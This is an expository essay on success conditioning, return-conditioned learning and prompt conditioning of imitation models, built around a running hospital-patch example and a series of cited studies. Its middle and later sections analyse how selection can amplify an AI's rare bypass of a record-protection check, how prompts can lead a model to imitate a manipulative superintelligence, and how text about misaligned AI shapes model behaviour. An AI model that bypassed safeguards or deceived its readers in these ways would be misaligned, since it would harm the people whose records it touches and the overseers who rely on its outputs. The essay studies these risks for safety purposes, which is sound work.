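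In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a "reinforced" version that, at each step, sets the target return to the best that any recorded episode achieved from the current situation. It can therefore *stitch* episodes together, following the good first half of one and then the good second half of another, which ordinary return conditioning generally can't do. On nine sets of robot data, this method's total score was 602, compared with 491, 524 and 503 for RvS with targets fixed at 70, 90 and 110 per cent of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. No fixed target suited every task. Raising it from 70 to 110 per cent reduced the score from 15 to 5 on one dataset and increased it from 65 to 106 on another.

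The reinforced version is never conditioned on a return outside the data, but that return may still have come from luck rather than skill. In the gamble, the best return is 100, so a program conditioned on it will gamble. In practice, Liu and colleagues estimate a high percentile instead of the maximum. The gamble succeeds in only 0.5 per cent of all episodes, so the 99th percentile is 10 and the model takes the sure reward, but at the 99.9th percentile it would gamble.

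Stitching can also move the model's behavior further from the engineer's than any single target would. If the program sets a target return at each of three steps that one episode in three achieves, each action can become three times as likely, and the whole sequence 27 times as likely. The engineer may never have carried out that sequence.

### Improvement equals movement

The policy in the coin-toss example is far worse than the best possible policy but much better than the demonstrator, so it can count as a failure or a success. Russo treats it as a success and shows exactly how much success conditioning improves on the starting policy.

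For each situation, he defines the *action influence* as the variance of the chance of success across the demonstrator's actions, divided by the square of its average. It is large when her choice of action makes a big difference to the result. He then proves that three quantities are equal in every situation:

- the relative increase in the chance of success, if the model makes this one decision and the demonstrator makes the rest
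- the chi-squared divergence of the model's choice from hers
- the action influence

In the table of repairs, the chance of success rises from 10 to 20.5 per cent, a relative increase of 1.05. The choices become 0.5, 1 and 4 times as likely, which gives a chi-squared divergence of $0.6\times0.25+0.3\times0+0.1\times9=1.05$. Their chances of success are also 0.5, 1 and 4 times the average, so the action influence is 1.05 too.

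Success conditioning also achieves the largest *first-order improvement* of any policy whose average chi-squared divergence from the demonstrator is at most the average action influence. This measure of improvement ignores the fact that a new policy also changes how often each situation arises. Researchers call this limit on divergence a *trust region*. The data determine its size, whereas in most trust-region methods a developer chooses it.

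The improvement can be tiny. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with probability 0.505, and the demonstrator takes each half the time. The conditioned model takes them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. That is 1 per cent of what always choosing the better action would gain. Developers can use the identity to detect this without running the new model. They can compute the chi-squared divergence from the two models, and if it is close to zero, the training has barely raised the success rate.

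### High thresholds can favour volatile actions

Improvement is guaranteed only if the success criterion matches the real aim. When returns vary continuously, Russo meets this requirement by labelling each episode a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the gamble, with 100 as the maximum return, the sure reward counts as a success 10 per cent of the time and the gamble 1 per cent of the time. The conditioned model chooses the sure reward 91 per cent of the time and earns 9.2 on average, up from 5.5.

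People more often choose a threshold and count every return above it as a success. Russo proves that for a single decision,

$$\frac{\text{improvement with the threshold}}{\text{improvement with the faithful criterion}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}\times\rho,$$

where $\tilde I$ and $I$ are the action influences under the threshold and the faithful criterion, and $\rho$ is the correlation between an action's chance of passing the threshold and its true value. A threshold can therefore speed up learning if it separates the actions more sharply, but it makes things worse if the correlation is negative. In the gamble, counting only a return of 100 as a success gives a correlation of −1. The ratio is −1.22, which matches a loss of 4.5 where the faithful criterion gains 3.7.

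His illustration has 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1. One is reliable and averages 0.9. The other 99 are volatile and average 0.5, with most of their rewards near 0 or near 1. The reliable action's reward exceeds a threshold of 0.8 92 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a typical volatile action, so conditioning on that threshold strongly favours the reliable action. At a threshold of 0.99, the figures are 1.5 per cent and 6.4 per cent, so conditioning makes the action with the highest average reward rarer.

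Filtering for successful episodes is a safety problem because it removes the bad results of volatile actions from the training data. Suppose a risky rewrite either makes the hospital's system extremely fast or corrupts the records. The filtered episodes include only the rewrites that worked, so the model learns to attempt the rewrite more often. As a result, it will also corrupt records more often.

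### Does exact conditioning prevent dangerous shifts?

Russo concludes that exact success conditioning can't make performance worse or cause a dangerous shift in behaviour. He argues that when it fails, it fails visibly, by hardly changing the policy. His conclusion is right about the success rate, but whether it also holds for a harm that the success criterion ignores depends on how much of the outcome the model doesn't control.

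For a single decision, the identity limits harm. If conditioning hardly improves the success rate, the chi-squared divergence is small, and so is the possible increase in harm. With $\delta$ at 1 in 1,000, the harm probability is at most 0.13 per cent in the example with 0.495 and 0.505. A model that doubles the success rate has a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a harm probability of at most 3.3 per cent. The harm probability also cannot exceed $\delta/p$.

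But suppose the model installs patches itself and has to deal with anything that happens. In nine episodes out of ten, nothing unusual occurs, and the patch meets the target one time in ten whatever the engineer does. In the tenth episode, a server fails halfway through, and she nearly always stops and reports a failure. Once in 1,000 such cases, she bypasses the check that protects the records and finishes the job, which always meets the target. Bypassing the check is the harm event, so $\delta$ is 1 in 10,000. The success rate $p$ across all episodes is 9 per cent, so the ceiling $\delta/p$ would be about 0.11 per cent.

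In the successful episodes, she bypassed the check every time a server failed, so a model trained on them does the same. Only about 1 in 900 of those episodes contains a bypass, because in most of them no server failed. But the model can't make servers fail less often, so it bypasses the check in 10 per cent of its own episodes, 1,000 times as often as she did and about 90 times the ceiling.

Russo's theorem holds here. The success rate rises from 9 to 19 per cent, a relative improvement of 1.1, which equals the average chi-squared divergence. But this average weights each situation by how often it arises in *successful* episodes, where server failures are very rare, so it barely reflects how completely the model's response to those failures has changed.

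The ceiling fails because bad luck can lower the chance of success between two decisions. Conditioning on success multiplies the probability of each action by the chance of success after it, divided by the chance just before it. If only the model's own actions change the chance of success, these factors multiply to at most $1/p$ over the episode. But after bad luck lowers that chance, the next factor can be much larger. So $\delta/p$ holds for a model that writes a text without outside input, but not necessarily for one that acts in an unpredictable world. The hospital can prevent the problem in this example by counting a safe stop as a success and a bypass as a failure.

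The request might instead include a limit on harm. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of the Decision Transformer that takes two targets, one for reward and one for total safety cost. The actual cost often differed from the target. Some models exceeded the limit, some were needlessly cautious, and some did both at different targets. The researchers therefore adjust the target through careful trials in the real environment, using a statistical model to predict which values are safe to try. They prove that this keeps the average cost within its limit with high probability, but their analysis also assumes a nearly deterministic world.

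### Many small rounds

Developers can repeat the process by letting the new model generate more episodes and training on the successful ones. If success depends only on the output, repeating the same test changes nothing after the first round, because everything the model now produces passes. Further rounds keep changing the model if success is partly random or if developers raise the threshold.

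Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, answer a question that Russo had left open, namely where the repetition leads. For a broad class of problems, they prove that performance approaches that of the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. An action the demonstrator never takes stays impossible, but one that she takes extremely rarely can end up as the only one the model takes. For a single decision where each action $a$ succeeds with a fixed probability $R(a)$, the policy after $k$ rounds is

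$$\pi_k(a)=\frac{\pi^d(a)\,R(a)^k}{\sum_b \pi^d(b)\,R(b)^k}.$$

Suppose the engineer bypasses the check one time in a million. Bypassing always succeeds, and everything else she does succeeds half the time.

| Rounds | Bypasses | Success rate | KL from the previous model (nats) | KL from the engineer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.1% | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 3.2% | 51.6% | 0.006 | 0.30 |
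| 20 | 51% | 76% | 0.06 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 97% | 99% | 0.008 | 13.3 |

Each round moves the model at most 0.06 nats from its predecessor and at most doubles the probability of a bypass, so someone who compares each model only with the previous one will see nothing alarming. The success rate also gives little warning, since it rises by less than two points in the first 15 rounds. Because the probability of a bypass roughly doubles each round while it is small, making the engineer 1,000 times less likely to bypass the check would delay the takeover by only about ten rounds.

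These figures assume exact conditioning on unlimited data. With 10,000 episodes a round, the early rounds would probably contain no bypass, and the result would depend on whether the network kept assigning the bypass a small probability. More data therefore improves the approximation but also makes a rare harmful action more likely to survive.

Raising the threshold moves the model away from the engineer much faster. Suppose success depends only on the patch, and in each round the hospital keeps the fastest tenth of the current model's patches. Each new model is 2.30 nats from the previous one. After six rounds, the model is 13.8 nats from the engineer and writes only patches from the fastest millionth of her distribution. If one in a million of her patches deletes the records and those patches are the fastest, the model now writes only patches that delete the records. Learning errors can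 also build up, because from the second round on each model learns from its predecessor's patches instead of hers.

The rounds can also be so small that developers don't recognize them as rounds. Russo shows that if developers make one small adjustment to the model after each batch of episodes and then generate a new batch, success conditioning becomes REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning. Such training can involve thousands of adjustments, and limiting the size of each one doesn't limit the total change. The hospital should therefore keep a copy of the original imitator and compare every new model with it. By computing a patch's probability under both models, the hospital can see how much more likely that patch has become.

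## Prompts supply evidence of quality, not quality itself

Prompting is the easiest way to ask for better work because, unlike filtering, ranking and retraining, it doesn't require anyone to measure how well a patch turned out. The hospital writes something above the fault report that suggests an excellent patch will follow, and the model continues from there. Suppose the hospital now uses a language model trained on the public web, so that the demonstrator is everyone whose writing the model learned from. The safety of a patch then depends partly on which of these people the model imitates, and the prompt largely determines that.

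### The hidden author

A purely predictive model treats a prompt as text that it has come across somewhere. What comes next depends on what kind of document this is, who wrote it and in what circumstances. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the continuation and $a$ for a possible author together with their situation. Then

$$Q(y\mid x)=\sum_a Q(a\mid x)\,Q(y\mid a,x),\qquad Q(a\mid x)=\frac{Q(a)\,Q(x\mid a)}{\sum_b Q(b)\,Q(x\mid b)}.$$

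The network doesn't have to list authors one by one, but a model that predicts text well must arrive at roughly these probabilities.

Suppose that the hospital adds the header "Tested fix: responds ten times faster" and that only three kinds of author matter. All the figures are invented.

| Author | Share of documents | Chance of writing the header | Share after the header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who measured the result | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
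| Ordinary programmer | 89.9% | 0.005% | 45% |
| Promoter who tested nothing | 10% | 0.05% | 50% |

About 1 document in 10,000 carries the header. The header makes an expert author 50 times as likely, but experts were so rare that half of the patches now come from imitating promoters. If only the experts' patches really are ten times faster, 5 per cent of the outputs succeed. Any harm that only promoters cause becomes five times as common.

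Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call a prompt of this kind an *observation conditional*. They compare collecting training data to pointing a camera at the world. A user can condition the model on what the camera shows, but not on the underlying facts. What the model infers about those facts depends on what it has already learned. If a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that has learned little about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake.

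### What a claim of success costs

A proof checker can select proofs that are correct, but prompting an imitator with the words "this proof is correct" can select only proofs that someone called correct, including mistaken proofs by people who were sure they were right.

The hospital's header has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so conditioning on it produces a KL divergence of $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, from the unconditioned imitator, counting the header as part of the document. The density ratio for the patches is capped at 10,000, so a one-in-a-million harm could rise to 1 per cent. The header gives a success rate of 5 per cent. Conditioning on success itself, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 here, would have produced a divergence of 6.9 nats and succeeded every time. Raising the success rate to only 5 per cent could have required as little as 0.15 nats.

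If the hospital tests every patch and keeps only the genuine successes, the header reduces the number of drafts it needs for each success from 1,000 to about 20. But the header and the test together loosen the bound by 12.2 nats, which raises the ceiling on a one-in-a-million harm to 20 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for testing without the header. Learning errors can also grow, because the $\varepsilon/p$ bound is loosest in rare contexts.

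The figure of 1 in 10,000 covers all headers that contain this claim. Any exact wording is far less likely, but if the wording gives no additional evidence about the author or the patch, it doesn't change the distribution of patches any further.

Repeating the claim in stronger terms achieves little, because a promoter would do the same. The hospital needs text that promoters seldom write. Suppose that experts always attach a detailed log of their measurements and the other authors do so 1 time in 100. Adding a log to the prompt then raises the experts' share from 5 to 84 per cent and adds another 2.8 nats of conditioning. To make a model treat a document as neither fiction nor a joke, Hubinger and colleagues similarly recommend including reports from several reliable sources and signed endorsements, and attaching dates and web addresses to the training text.

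Hubinger and colleagues gave an early GPT-3.5 model only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution existed, as most documents with that title would. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front, after a research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and outlined the report's contents. The longer heading got the model to predict a document that claims success, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody could tell whether this was the best solution the model could produce.

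Asking for a text from the future has a similar weakness. A model asked for research from 2050 may write what someone today would write under that date. In one experiment, a GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same text with an earlier date. The pattern was uneven, and the model also accepted a report of July snow in New York.

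Very unlikely details can also reveal that the text is a prompt. A model trained on many prompts may then continue the text by writing a longer prompt. Hubinger and colleagues think developers have to solve this problem anyway, since a model that only extends prompts is useless.

### When the likeliest author is an AI system

Human authors very rarely produce work beyond what any human has done. A prompt that implies such work is therefore evidence that the author isn't human. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer.

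To see how quickly the inference can change, suppose that a model initially gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a document's author being a highly capable AI system. Suppose also that such a system is 10,000 times as likely as a human to write what the prompt describes. Both numbers are hypothetical. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 10{,}000\approx 10,$$

so the probability of an AI author is about 91 per cent. The engineer's good record, or anyone else's, is then no longer evidence about most of the outputs.

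Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model could predict what a malign superintelligence would write to manipulate its readers, such as a supposed solution to alignment that might be a trap. Text isn't dangerous merely because an AI system wrote it. The model's prediction would be imperfect, but they argue that it could still do harm, just as nobody should trust the advice of a human researcher who is trying as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. The training data doesn't need to contain any such text, because it's enough for the model to have learned that these systems could exist.

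They also argue that no prompt can make this possibility arbitrarily small. Suppose the model gives a probability $\delta$ to a malign superintelligence being already at work, and that it could fake any observation a user might ask for. If human authors produce the requested text with probability $r$, the malign author's share of the outputs is

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta+(1-\delta)\,r}.$$

With $\delta$ at one in a million, the share is 1 per cent if $r$ is 1 in 10,000, 50 per cent if $r$ is also one in a million, and 99 per cent if $r$ is 1 in 100 million. The denominator is the total probability $p$ of the requested text, so the share equals the ceiling $\delta/p$. The share reaches this ceiling because the harmful author always produces the requested text.

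Much of the argument depends on this last assumption. A hidden superintelligence would need a reason to publish exactly the document that a hospital or laboratory later describes in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the threshold falls in proportion if it would do so only some of the time. They also mention that the model's predictions might reflect a less sinister explanation, such as a world in which the research field is further along. The direction of the inference is convincing, but nobody has measured how improbable a request must be before malign authors dominate.

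### Keeping the predicted author human

Most proposed remedies try to make AI authors less likely in the world that the prompt describes. A user could ask only about the near future, or describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories or investment in AI has collapsed. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war in which enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. But each added event makes the prompt less probable, and none can push the chance of a malign author below the threshold set by $\delta$.

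Training only on older text lowers $\delta$ itself, since fewer people then had reason to suspect that a superintelligence existed, but it also discards useful data. Developers could instead remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict it. That requires a nearly perfect filter, and a malign system could still get humans to write what it wants.

Another option is to accept that some authors will be AI systems and describe a world where developers build them by safe methods. This helps only if someone already knows a safe method, so the researchers treat it mainly as a backstop. They have little hope for restricting outputs to machine-checkable proofs, because almost nothing they would want from a powerful model takes that form. Asking the model for a good prompt is a smaller request than asking for a solution, but the user still has to trust the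 answer.

Splitting a large request into smaller ones and running them in parallel can help. If a human might plausibly write each piece, none of them strongly suggests an AI author. But if the runs are independent, each one adds another chance of getting a malign author. Feeding each output into the next prompt is worse, because a year's research then seems to appear overnight, which makes a human author less plausible.

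The most practical suggestion is to use less demanding prompts. A user can try increasingly demanding prompts, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes an AI author more likely without improving the work. The hospital could do this with its test program, as long as it counts the comparison as selection.

Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful prompts can safely get a predictive model to do any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, say five years. They call this level "max human". They don't expect safety beyond it, because a prompt for more capable work almost guarantees that the model will predict an AI author. No experiment supports this hope. It also depends on the model knowing what an unusually capable group would write, although the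 training data contain few examples.

Self-fulfilling predictions are a separate danger that makes the requirement stricter. If the model predicts that people will act on its output, it may select a prediction that makes itself true. For instance, a forecast that a share price will fall may cause the fall by leading people to sell. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that avoiding this probably means having the model predict a world with no powerful AI systems, even benign ones.

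### How much text AI systems already write

An early GPT-3.5 model showed a hint of the problem. Given the heading "The future of AI", it generated a bland article that ended with an attribution to "an AI writer". AI-written text has become far more common since then.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors in their AI-text detectors. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

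Other figures differ partly because they count different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published by the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages from July 2026, and on 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Graphite, a marketing agency, counts only new articles and finds that AI systems mainly wrote 49.9 per cent of them in early 2026, about the same share as a year earlier. These last two figures are higher because they cover only newer pages. The gap between Pew's 10 per cent and Visokay and colleagues' 24 per cent is harder to explain. Both studies draw on Common Crawl and use the same main detector, and Visokay and colleagues find more AI text in English than in other languages, so Pew's focus on English doesn't explain its lower figure. Visokay and colleagues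 also correct for text that the detector misses, which may account for part of the difference.

If a model's training data matched the web, its starting probability for an AI author would therefore be about 24 per cent instead of 1 in 1,000. A prompt ten times as likely to come from an AI system as from a human would raise the probability to 76 per cent. Developers select and filter their data, so the real starting probability could be much lower. Most of the AI text is routine writing from commercial chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how readily a model would predict a malign author.

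The share of pages with AI text also varies by type of website. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how well connected they are and found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages in the best-connected group, compared with 27.5 per cent in the least connected. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 1 in 10 pages at .com addresses in 2026, but only around 1 in 100 at .edu and .gov addresses. A prompt that resembles a page from a university's website should therefore make a human author more likely, as long as the model treats the page as genuine.

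### What expert personas change

Many users begin a prompt with a phrase such as "you are an expert cardiologist", which asks for quality without explaining how to achieve it. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, 2026) tested whether this works by giving GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, 1,140 open-ended questions with and without an expert role. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced it.

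| | No role | Generic expert | Expert chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Average of all measures | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

The answers read more like an expert's but were no more accurate. Roles helped somewhat with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, but made explanations of concepts worse. These results would be expected if the phrase selects text that *sounds* expert, though a model trained to follow instructions might also produce them by following the request to sound like an expert.

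Telling a model to act as an expert can make it less accurate on tests with a correct answer. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a score of 71.6 per cent without a persona on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A short expert persona reduced the score to 68.0 per cent and a long one to 66.3 per cent. In one case, a small model correctly found the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but gave a wrong answer when told to be a mathematician. But personas improved format and tone, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of manipulative requests that the models refused on one test from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent.

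Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight more recent models on tasks from real conversations. They gave each model the same tasks with and without a role, and added formatting rules that a program could check. With the role, depth of expertise rose by 18 to 20 points on a 100-point scale for four Qwen models and by 8 for GPT-5.4, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compliance with the formatting rules fell in every model, by 17 to 30 points. In their example, a model playing a cardiologist wrote a more expert guideline on heart failure than it did without the role, but it invented a reference and broke a formatting rule. Unsupported details like that reference became more common in six of the eight models, but no model's rate changed by more than 2.5 points.

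Some results are more favourable. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) claims 12 to 44 per cent higher accuracy across 20 models when prompts combine a role with an instruction to reason step by step. Only the gain beyond what step-by-step reasoning achieves alone can be attributed to the role. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) finds that stronger models tend to benefit more from roles, while weaker ones gain little or get worse. According to a summary in *mimeo* (2026), an earlier comparison of nine models on 27 tasks found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the persona also had strong effects. A role may therefore help on a given task, but the user has to test it to find out. For the hospital, the formatting failures are the most worrying finding, since its instructions to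 the model may include safety checks.

### When training text describes misaligned AI

Developers often tell a model that it is an AI assistant. If the model is predicting text, it then continues as an AI system would, and much of its training text about AI systems consists of stories and articles in which they misbehave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that such text could become a self-fulfilling prophecy and suggests filtering it out of the training data.

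Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model with different amounts of text about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third, the researchers added invented documents about AI systems behaving badly, and for the fourth, invented documents about AI systems behaving well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices. The invented documents covered scenarios like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

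| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

This is good evidence that text about AI systems affects what a model does when a prompt casts it as an AI system. It is weaker evidence that stories about misaligned AI make models misaligned, because the added documents about bad behaviour had no effect on the other scenarios. Good examples helped much more than filtering did. The test was also narrow, since choosing the safer of two written options may not predict what a model would do with real access to the hospital's records.

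The differences partly survived further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the models' ranking before instruction training didn't predict their ranking afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove in later training.

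### Why instruction training breaks the simple reading

The hidden-author formula assumes that the model still predicts text as it would appear in its training data. Most models in use have learned to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For these models, "you are an expert" is mainly an instruction and only partly evidence about who wrote the document.

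Hu and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to personas depends on this later training. When given a persona, models trained more thoroughly to obey such prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU, but their refusals improved more. In models trained on another model's written-out reasoning, every persona improved reasoning, coding and science answers, whatever expertise it described. The researchers suggest that any long, structured prompt triggered the kind of reasoning these models had learned to imitate. If the personas had worked as clues about the author, they would have helped only when their expertise matched the question.

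Hubinger and colleagues had hoped that the trained model could still be understood as a predictor, conditioned on something that earns a high reward. They call this the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*. The mathematics supports it in the ideal case, where reinforcement learning with a KL penalty exponentially tilts the model's predictions towards outputs with high rewards. The reward then acts like a second piece of evidence alongside the prompt. In the hospital's example, the header alone produces 5 per cent of patches from experts, 45 per cent from ordinary programmers and 50 per cent from promoters. If the people who rated answers liked the promoters' confident tone, training might multiply the weight of promoters' patches by four, and the experts' share would fall to 2 per cent. If the reward instead came from real speed tests and multiplied the weight of experts' patches by 100, their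 share would rise to 84 per cent. The same header can therefore produce very different patches from two models that began with the same predictions.

Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Several conditions may fit the same rewards. For example, "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" predict the same well-rated answers. Training might also turn the parts of the network that predict goal-directed people into a system that pursues a goal of its own. In that case, rewording the prompt would not make it safe.

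Even before such training, a language model may not be the predictor that the argument requires. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that only appears to predict. They think it implausible that a very capable model could simulate an author without modelling the surrounding world, since what people write depends on what is happening around them. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model reasons correctly about unusual worlds. Their examples are also less clear than they look, because the GPT-3.5 models had already learned to follow instructions, and they report that the "ARC Technical Report" example didn't seem to work on a model with only predictive training.

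If the hospital uses a model trained to follow instructions, it therefore can't calculate the header's effect from the header's probability. It has to generate patches with and without the header and compare their speed and failures. The 3,000 clean patches it collected without the header are no longer enough, because they came from a different distribution.

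## Why superhuman results are exponentially rare in human behaviour

So far, the hospital has mostly asked for successes with probabilities like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, which are common enough for $\delta/p$ to give a useful ceiling on harm. People often want results much further from ordinary human work. Suppose the hospital wants to move all its records to a new system in one night, without a single error. The job takes $k$ steps, and the engineer gets each one right with probability $s$, whatever happens at the others. Her probability of getting them all right, and the cost of conditioning on it, are

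$$p=s^k,\qquad \ln\frac1p=k\ln\frac1s.$$

With $s=0.5$ and $k=50$, she succeeds about once in $10^{15}$ attempts, and conditioning on success gives a KL divergence of 34.7 nats from her usual behaviour. She is capable of each step, but she will almost certainly never get all fifty right in one night. The exponent also makes her chance of success very sensitive to skill. At $s=0.9$, she succeeds about 1 time in 190, and the divergence is only 5.3 nats.

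A single piece of work can also be extremely rare. If quality is normally distributed, the probability of a patch at least six standard deviations above the engineer's average is about 1 in a billion, a surprisal of 20.7 nats. This figure depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail, which nobody can check that far out. If the share of patches more than $t$ standard deviations above average were $1/t^3$ for large $t$, the probability would be 1 in 216.

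### Where the guarantee runs out

Once $p$ falls below $\delta$, the ceiling $\delta/p$ exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. For a job made of independent steps, this happens when the number of steps $k$ exceeds $\ln(1/\delta)/\ln(1/s)$. The table gives the largest number of steps for which the ceiling is below 1.

| Chance of getting a step right | $\delta$ = 1 in 1,000 | $\delta$ = 1 in a million | $\delta$ = 1 in a trillion |
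|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 131 | 262 |
| 0.99 | 687 | 1,374 | 2,749 |

If $s$ is 0.5, making the engineer a million times more careful allows only 20 more steps. To keep the chance of harm below 1 per cent on the fifty-step job, she would have to cause harm less than once in $10^{17}$ attempts.

An empty guarantee doesn't mean that harm is likely. That depends on how often harmful attempts pass the hospital's test. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a genuine success and $r$ the share of harmful attempts that pass. The harmful share of everything that passes is then

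$$h=\frac{\delta r}{p_0+\delta r}.$$

Suppose one attempt in a million destroys the records, and 1 in 1,000 of those attempts still passes, perhaps because the test reads an old copy. On the ten-step job, about one passing attempt in a million is harmful. On the fifty-step job, only about one passing attempt in a million is genuine. The test and the engineer are the same, but genuine successes are now far rarer than harmful attempts that pass. For the same reason, a request for superhuman text can make an AI author more likely than a human one.

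### When the steps depend on one another

If the steps aren't independent, the chance of getting them all right is still a product, $p=s_1s_2\cdots s_k$, but the factors can differ. Here $s_i$ is the chance of getting step $i$ right after getting all the earlier ones right. These chances may rise as the job goes on, because a run of correct steps is evidence that the engineer is having a good night.

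Suppose that on 1 night in 1,000 she gets each step right with probability 0.95, and on all other nights with probability 0.5. Her average per step hardly changes, but she completes the job about once in 13,000 nights, so the negative log-probability of success is 9.5 nats instead of 34.7. Almost all the successes come from the good nights. If the hospital knows that she is no more likely to cause harm on those nights, it can use them as its reference distribution. She completes the job on 7.7 per cent of them, so conditioning on success multiplies the probability of harm by at most 13.

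Dependence can make harm more common too, because an elaborate harm is exponentially rare only if no single cause could produce all its parts. If a disaster requires ten independent mistakes, each with a probability of 1 in 100, then $\delta$ is $10^{-20}$. Even on the fifty-step job, the ceiling would be about 1 in 90,000. But a saboteur would take all ten steps on purpose, so $\delta$ would be roughly the probability that someone intends sabotage.

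### A check after every step

If the hospital can test only finished attempts, it needs about $10^{15}$ of them to get one success, which would take 36 million years at one attempt per second. The need for so many attempts also limits the danger, because someone who can test only 10,000 attempts can't make any output more than 10,000 times as likely.

A reliable check after each step removes this limit. The imitator repeats each step until it passes, which takes two draws on average, so the whole job takes about 100 draws. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves a similar gap for a simple task of writing $D$ symbols. Checking every symbol takes $2D$ calls to the model on average, compared with $2^D D$ for checking only finished answers.

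The output is nevertheless the same as if the hospital had waited for a complete success. Each accepted step is twice as likely as before, so a finished run is $2^{50}$ times as likely, and the divergence from the engineer is still 34.7 nats. If the hospital keeps the best of 100 whole drafts, harm is at most $100\,\delta$, but if it uses the 100 draws to select single steps, it has no useful upper bound. The number of draws is therefore a poor guide to risk unless we also know what was selected at each draw.

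Checking each step gives exactly the same distribution as selecting whole successful runs only if every acceptable step leaves the same chance of finishing. Suppose the engineer starts with a standard method half the time and an unusual one otherwise, and both pass the first check. She then gets the second step right 90 per cent of the time after the standard method and 10 per cent after the unusual one. Overall she succeeds half the time, and 10 per cent of her successes use the unusual method. With step-by-step checks, that share rises to 50 per cent, because the imitator retries the second step until it works. Successful runs of the unusual method are now ten times as likely as they were for the engineer, although $1/p$ is only 2. If those runs are harmful, the probability of harm now exceeds $\delta/p$. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* also warns that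 accepting or rejecting each symbol may not reproduce the conditional distribution.

To reproduce the effect of conditioning on success, a step-by-step check has to estimate how likely the imitator is to finish successfully from each point, and accept steps in proportion to that chance. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the *value* of a partial answer, and shows that a check with exact values reproduces conditioning exactly, using computation roughly proportional to the number of steps.

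### When the checks are wrong

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *soundness* errors, where a check accepts a wrong step, from *completeness* errors, where it rejects a correct one. The two have very different effects. If the hospital's check rejects a tenth of correct steps at random, the fifty-step job takes 111 draws instead of 100 and still comes out right. If the check accepts 1 per cent of wrong steps, 39 per cent of finished jobs contain at least one error. On a harder job, where the engineer gets each step right only a tenth of the time, that figure rises to 99 per cent, because the check is now applied to many more wrong steps for each correct one.

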